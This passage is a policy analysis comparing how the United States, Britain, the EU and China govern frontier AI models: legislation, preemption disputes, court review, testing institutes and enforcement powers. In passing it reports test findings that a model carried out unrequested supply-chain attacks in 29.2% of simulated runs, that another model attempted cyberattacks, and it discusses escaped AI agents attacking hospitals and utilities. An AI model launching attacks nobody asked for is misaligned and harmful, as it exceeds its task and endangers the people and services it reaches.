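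Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told The New Republic, for *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027*, that the original bill was ironic because it drew on the California and New York laws it would displace. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would meet his objection, but it would also remove much of what industry wanted from a federal law, a single set of rules. Trahan may gain Democrats and lose Republicans by adopting a floor, and with 56 Democratic senators and a likely hostile president, she needs votes from both parties.

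### A rival bill

Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would let Homeland Security, rather than Commerce, order a slowdown or shutdown. It would also require developers to report security incidents.

For now, Commerce seems a better choice than Homeland Security to control the switch. CAISI's testers work at Commerce, and unless Congress moved them or hired new ones, Homeland Security would have to rely on another department to tell it when to use the switch. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, is also short of staff. But CISA already works with the hospitals and utilities that an out-of-control model might attack, while Commerce promotes American technology exports and might hesitate to shut down a successful product.

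### What the states already require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

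New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and the attorney general can sue. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in spring 2026 to increase transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

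Anthropic endorsed California's bill before it passed, while technology trade groups opposed it. OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice. Both companies spoke well of New York's law after its governor signed it but still wanted a federal one. By then legislators had brought New York's rules closer to California's, so the extra cost to a company already complying in California was probably small.

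These state laws don't replace testing, because California and New York can't examine a model before release or hold it back. California's reporting rule also didn't catch the Hugging Face break-in. But while a developer can decline the federal review and say nothing, in California it must still publish its framework and can face a fine if it lies about the risks. State officials also don't work for the president. If the White House learned of a dangerous incident and kept quiet, California officials might still get a report.

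The states may do more next year. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, and they won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Attempts to override state laws

The administration first asked Congress to block state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on them from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump then issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. (The Justice Department's newer task force mostly coordinates the department's own AI cases.) The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme.

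In March 2026 the White House asked Congress again, this time for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

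EPIC has the stronger legal argument, at least on the order. A federal statute or a valid regulation under one can override state law, but a president's instruction to his own staff can't. The Justice Department can still argue in court that a state law burdens interstate commerce or forces companies to speak, but a judge has to agree. The Supreme Court made the commerce argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states.

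The administration got its best result in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department both challenged in court the state's 2024 law, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notice to consumers. The lawsuits may have helped, but Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and Colorado had already postponed it in 2025.

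Utah gave way to the White House without a lawsuit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. In February a White House office wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". The letter had no legal force. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia unseated a sitting Republican senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, so other Republicans may conclude that defying the White House on AI is less risky than it looked. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back.

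The industry argues for a single standard on the grounds that companies can't follow 50 different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and it estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The count covers every kind of AI law, but only three states have frontier-safety laws of the kind the FRONTIER Act targets, and a company can comply with California's and New York's using much the same documents. The industry's argument would be stronger if a dozen more states wrote their own versions.

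### What courts can review

A company that objects to federal action usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means badly reasoned. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency under this act, so nobody can use it to challenge the June order itself, but they can use it to challenge what officials do under the order. The order says it gives nobody a right to sue, but this doesn't prevent such challenges because the act provides that right.

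To be challenged in court, a decision has to be final and have legal consequences, which makes the pre-release review hard to contest. If the NSA director designates a model, its developer has no new legal duty because it can decline to take part, so a judge would probably dismiss the case. Measures that are voluntary on paper are harder to challenge in court, even when a company feels it had no choice.

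Informal pressure is also hard to challenge. In 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing someone's speech. OpenAI might have tried a similar argument when the White House asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. It would have had to show that the request was a threat and that releasing a model is a form of speech, a question that remains unsettled. It would also have had to be willing to fight the government, and it complied instead.

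Export controls have legal consequences, but in the Export Control Reform Act, Congress exempted them from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still claim that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. Esquel, a Hong Kong textile group, made the second claim after Commerce put one of its Chinese businesses on the Entity List. The D.C. Circuit rejected it in 2022 because Esquel had not shown a clear enough violation. The objection that using a chatbot isn't an "export" is stronger than Esquel's, though it would have to meet the same high standard.

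A court may also never reach the question, because Commerce withdrew its controls on Fable 5 a week after an Anthropic customer sued. But the withdrawal ends the case only if the government shows that it won't reimpose the controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back.

Judges have more law to apply when the government attaches conditions to contracts. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit struck down an order by President Clinton that barred federal contractors from permanently replacing striking workers, because it conflicted with federal labour law. If Trump made the pre-release review a condition of federal contracts, developers would cite that case. But there is not yet a federal law on frontier models for such a condition to conflict with. The FRONTIER Act might provide one, since it limits how any official may restrict a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

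Even a successful suit takes time. Anthropic waited more than five months for its first final ruling against the Pentagon's blacklisting, and a second court then upheld part of the blacklisting. A developer that loses a month of sales on its newest model may find it cheaper to settle with the department than to pursue a suit it would win.

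## How do other governments divide the same work?

British officials who think a new model is too dangerous can warn its developer and the prime minister. Since August 2026, officials in Brussels have also been able to demand documents from the developer, and the European Commission can restrict the model's sale. Chinese officials can refuse to register a chatbot built on the model. In Washington, legal power, expertise, money and closeness to the president are hard to separate. Britain, the EU and China combine these sources of influence differently, so comparing the three helps show which sources matter.

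### Britain's testers

Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and it became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham abolished that department when he became prime minister in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that AISI "will move" to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. AISI's website still listed it under the old department on 30 November. The website is probably out of date, because the Cabinet Office was announcing AISI's senior appointments by September.

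AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, criticized the reorganization, warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganize departments at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Such departures are a serious risk for AISI because it competes with AI companies for staff.

AISI receives £66 million a year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly nine times the $10 million CAISI receives from Congress. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the gap slightly lower, at about eight times. Transformer puts it at almost six times, mainly because it counts $15 million for CAISI, including a temporary loan. The nine-fold gap is the better long-term guide because it leaves out the loan.

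The gap will grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI another £120 million in October, without specifying the period it would cover. The money would almost triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, but increase it by less than half if spread over four.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models by July, according to DSIT (2026). CAISI has roughly 30 people in total. AISI also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers, so it depends less on developers for computing power.

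The same October package includes a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, supported by up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is separate from AISI, but accepting the credits gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models it tests.

### Links to spies and prime ministers

AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. Adam Beaumont, a recent AISI director, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. In October the government asked AISI, the NCSC and the culture and digital department to develop ways to contain AI agents that attack other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the budget that month included £40 million for a National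 Agentic Security Unit to investigate such incidents.

The British testers work closely with intelligence agencies, as CAISI does through its taskforce. But Britain has kept a research institute at the centre of the work, whereas the American review puts the NSA there.

AISI's connection to the prime minister has been unusually direct. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to a new AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had earlier led OpenAI's governance team, and Collin Burns reportedly lost his job at CAISI because of a similar background.

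AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November to warn that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The next day the prime minister's office published the letter, and Burnham cited it to a parliamentary committee while calling for an international agreement on AI at the G20 summit he will host in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

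This is good evidence that AISI can influence what a prime minister says. It is weaker evidence that the letter changed his mind, because the letter's date suggests his office may have wanted it for the hearing. Burnham had also spoken to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis the day before that date, so company leaders in Britain can reach the head of government too.

### What a British test can change

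AISI cannot make a developer submit a model, change it or delay its release. Its access depends on voluntary agreements.

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra shows that outsiders can read a finding and still learn little about what happened afterwards. OpenAI let the institute examine the model before beginning to release it on 3 September. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra had completed unrequested supply-chain attacks, which compromise software the victim relies on, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6. The test ran with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the figures don't describe what ordinary users would encounter.

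OpenAI released a public version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. It is unclear whether AISI's test contributed to those safeguards, because OpenAI was already worried about the model's hacking abilities. Refusing requests also only partly protects against attacks that no user requested. OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI in their earlier safety documents, which is better evidence that developers take the institute seriously.

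British ministers have promised to legislate where necessary and plan to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on AI and society, said the October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She noted that any reporting duty might fall on the operators of essential services that are attacked, such as hospitals. A hospital could report an attack without knowing that an escaped AI agent was responsible.

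### When Washington asked developers to wait

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

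That is a sensible reason for a short delay, because a model that can find flaws in American networks is dangerous until someone fixes those flaws. It is a weaker reason to withhold the model from an ally whose testers might find dangers that the Americans miss.

Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined twice within a month to submit a model. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the Trump administration had "blocked" testing bodies outside the US. This overstates the case, because officials made a request and AISI was able to test Astra before its release.

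On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he credited conversations with the Americans but warned that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

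AISI's money and expertise had not protected its access. The National Cyber Director's office has no legal power over developers, but it could apparently interrupt that access with a request. Diplomacy then seems to have restored it. Narayan would want credit for that, but AISI's budget and skills had not changed in those few weeks.

### The European Union's legal powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises developers of general-purpose models under the 2024 AI Act, but the Commission itself makes the formal decisions.

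Every such developer must document its models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act.

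The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. CAISI and AISI have no equivalent power, so they can only complain if a developer stops answering their questions.

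The law does not require permission before a release, so a developer can launch a model while the AI Office is still reading its safety report. The Commission must give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. This process is slower than the one used in June, when a letter took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline within hours, but it gives the company a much better chance to show that officials are wrong.

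The AI Office may also lack enough people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can hire outside experts to evaluate a model, but someone in the office still has to judge a developer's claim that a dangerous behaviour is harmless.

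### What the member states do

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on particular uses of AI, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so national authorities can't use those rules to fine OpenAI. If a French employer uses a hiring tool built on an American model, French officials may have to deal with the tool while the AI Office deals with the model.

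Member states also advise the Commission through a joint board, and their governments helped write the law. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules on general-purpose models with self-regulation. The French developer Mistral had lobbied against strict rules, and one of its advisers, Cédric O, was a former French digital minister. The three governments failed, although the final law puts its heaviest duties only on the most advanced models. Mistral's connections probably helped it get the French government's attention, but France needed the agreement of other governments and the European Parliament. An American company leader who persuades the president to change an executive order does not need comparable agreement from anyone else.

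### How companies shaped the code of practice

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies must show that they meet their legal duties, and following the code is easier than showing it another way.

Independent experts wrote the code after receiving comments from nearly 1,000 participants. AI developers also had separate workshops with the experts. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave the companies better access than civil society groups had. The complaint has some merit, though the experts could hardly have written workable testing rules without asking the companies how they test.

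The drafts changed in ways that many developers welcomed. The third draft, for example, no longer required every advanced developer to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and listed it among the risks to consider. Company lobbying may have contributed, but the experts also had to keep the code within the terms of the law, and the drafts don't show which mattered more.

Some companies still thought the code went too far. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. The industry got only some of what it wanted, because the code still requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons.

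### Enforcement since August

Before August the AI Office relied on persuasion. The European Commission says that it received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, and that most of the relevant companies were following the code. This is the regulator's own account, and the Commission doesn't identify in it any model that a company changed as a result.

No model developer appears to have been fined in the first four months of enforcement. That is too soon to conclude that the law is ineffective, since even a straightforward case would need evidence, preliminary findings and a reply. A better test will come when a large American developer first resists a formal request.

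Political pressure has delayed another part of the law. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, to December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products by a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Enforcement against model developers still began on time.

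American pressure could make that enforcement harder. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A commissioner deciding whether to fine OpenAI would probably have to consider the risk of retaliatory tariffs on European cars.

### China's registration system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees the registration of generative AI services that are offered to the public and could influence public opinion. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it launches such a service. The company's local cyberspace office usually examines the application first. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, sets out what to test. In its 2024 guidance, it told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and said a model should refuse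 at least 95% of the questions on a list of prohibited ones. Many of the forbidden topics are political. The system therefore tests a chatbot's answers more thoroughly than the model's capabilities, although TC260 has also published guidance on cyberattacks and loss of control.

Other Chinese agencies promote the industry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supports developers and helps write industrial standards, the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and the National Development and Reform Commission coordinates plans to spread AI through the economy. Their aims can conflict with the CAC's, since a long security assessment delays products they want companies to adopt.

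The Communist Party settles such conflicts above the ministries. The CAC is also the office of a party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping leads, and another party commission, created in 2023, directs science and technology policy. So the officials who register models answer directly to party leaders. But the party has not strictly controlled every danger. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the American and British tests. Chinese leaders may have judged the risk acceptable, or the registration process may not have tested for it.

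### Comparing the sources of influence

Legal power gives officials the most control over a company that doesn't want to cooperate. Commerce showed this in June, and the European Commission could eventually do the same. But the EU can only keep a model off its own market, so its influence depends on how much a developer wants European customers. The United States can also put pressure on the leading developers through their headquarters, staff and government contracts, which may be why a request alone kept a model from Britain.

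Expertise matters most when a developer is willing to listen. If AISI finds a flaw, the company may prefer to fix it before release, but AISI cannot require a fix that would mean cancelling the release. Money helps AISI hire people who can find such flaws, but a larger budget would not have protected CAISI from the White House.

The British and American testing centres, AISI and CAISI, both moved closer to the head of government in 2026, with opposite results. Prime Minister Burnham used AISI's warning in public, while the White House had CAISI's assessments stopped. The warning suited Burnham because he wants Britain to lead on AI safety and has few large developers to protect. Like CAISI, AISI has no statute guaranteeing its independence, so a prime minister with different aims could silence it.

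| Government | Legal power over models | Technical capacity | Political control | Companies' access to officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Can impose export controls; pre-release review is voluntary | CAISI has a small expert staff; the NSA has classified hacking expertise | President, through the White House and departments | Direct calls to the president; private comments on drafts |
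| Britain | AISI has none over releases | AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff | Prime minister, through the Cabinet Office | Voluntary testing agreements; calls with the prime minister |
| European Union | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict sales and fine developers | AI Office can hire outside experts; Pour Demain considers its staffing inadequate | Commission, with advice from member states | Workshops on the code; compliance dialogues |
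| China | Can refuse to register public AI services | CAC offices and TC260; little public evidence on tests for dangerous abilities | Communist Party commissions | Work on technical standards; private contacts are hard to document |
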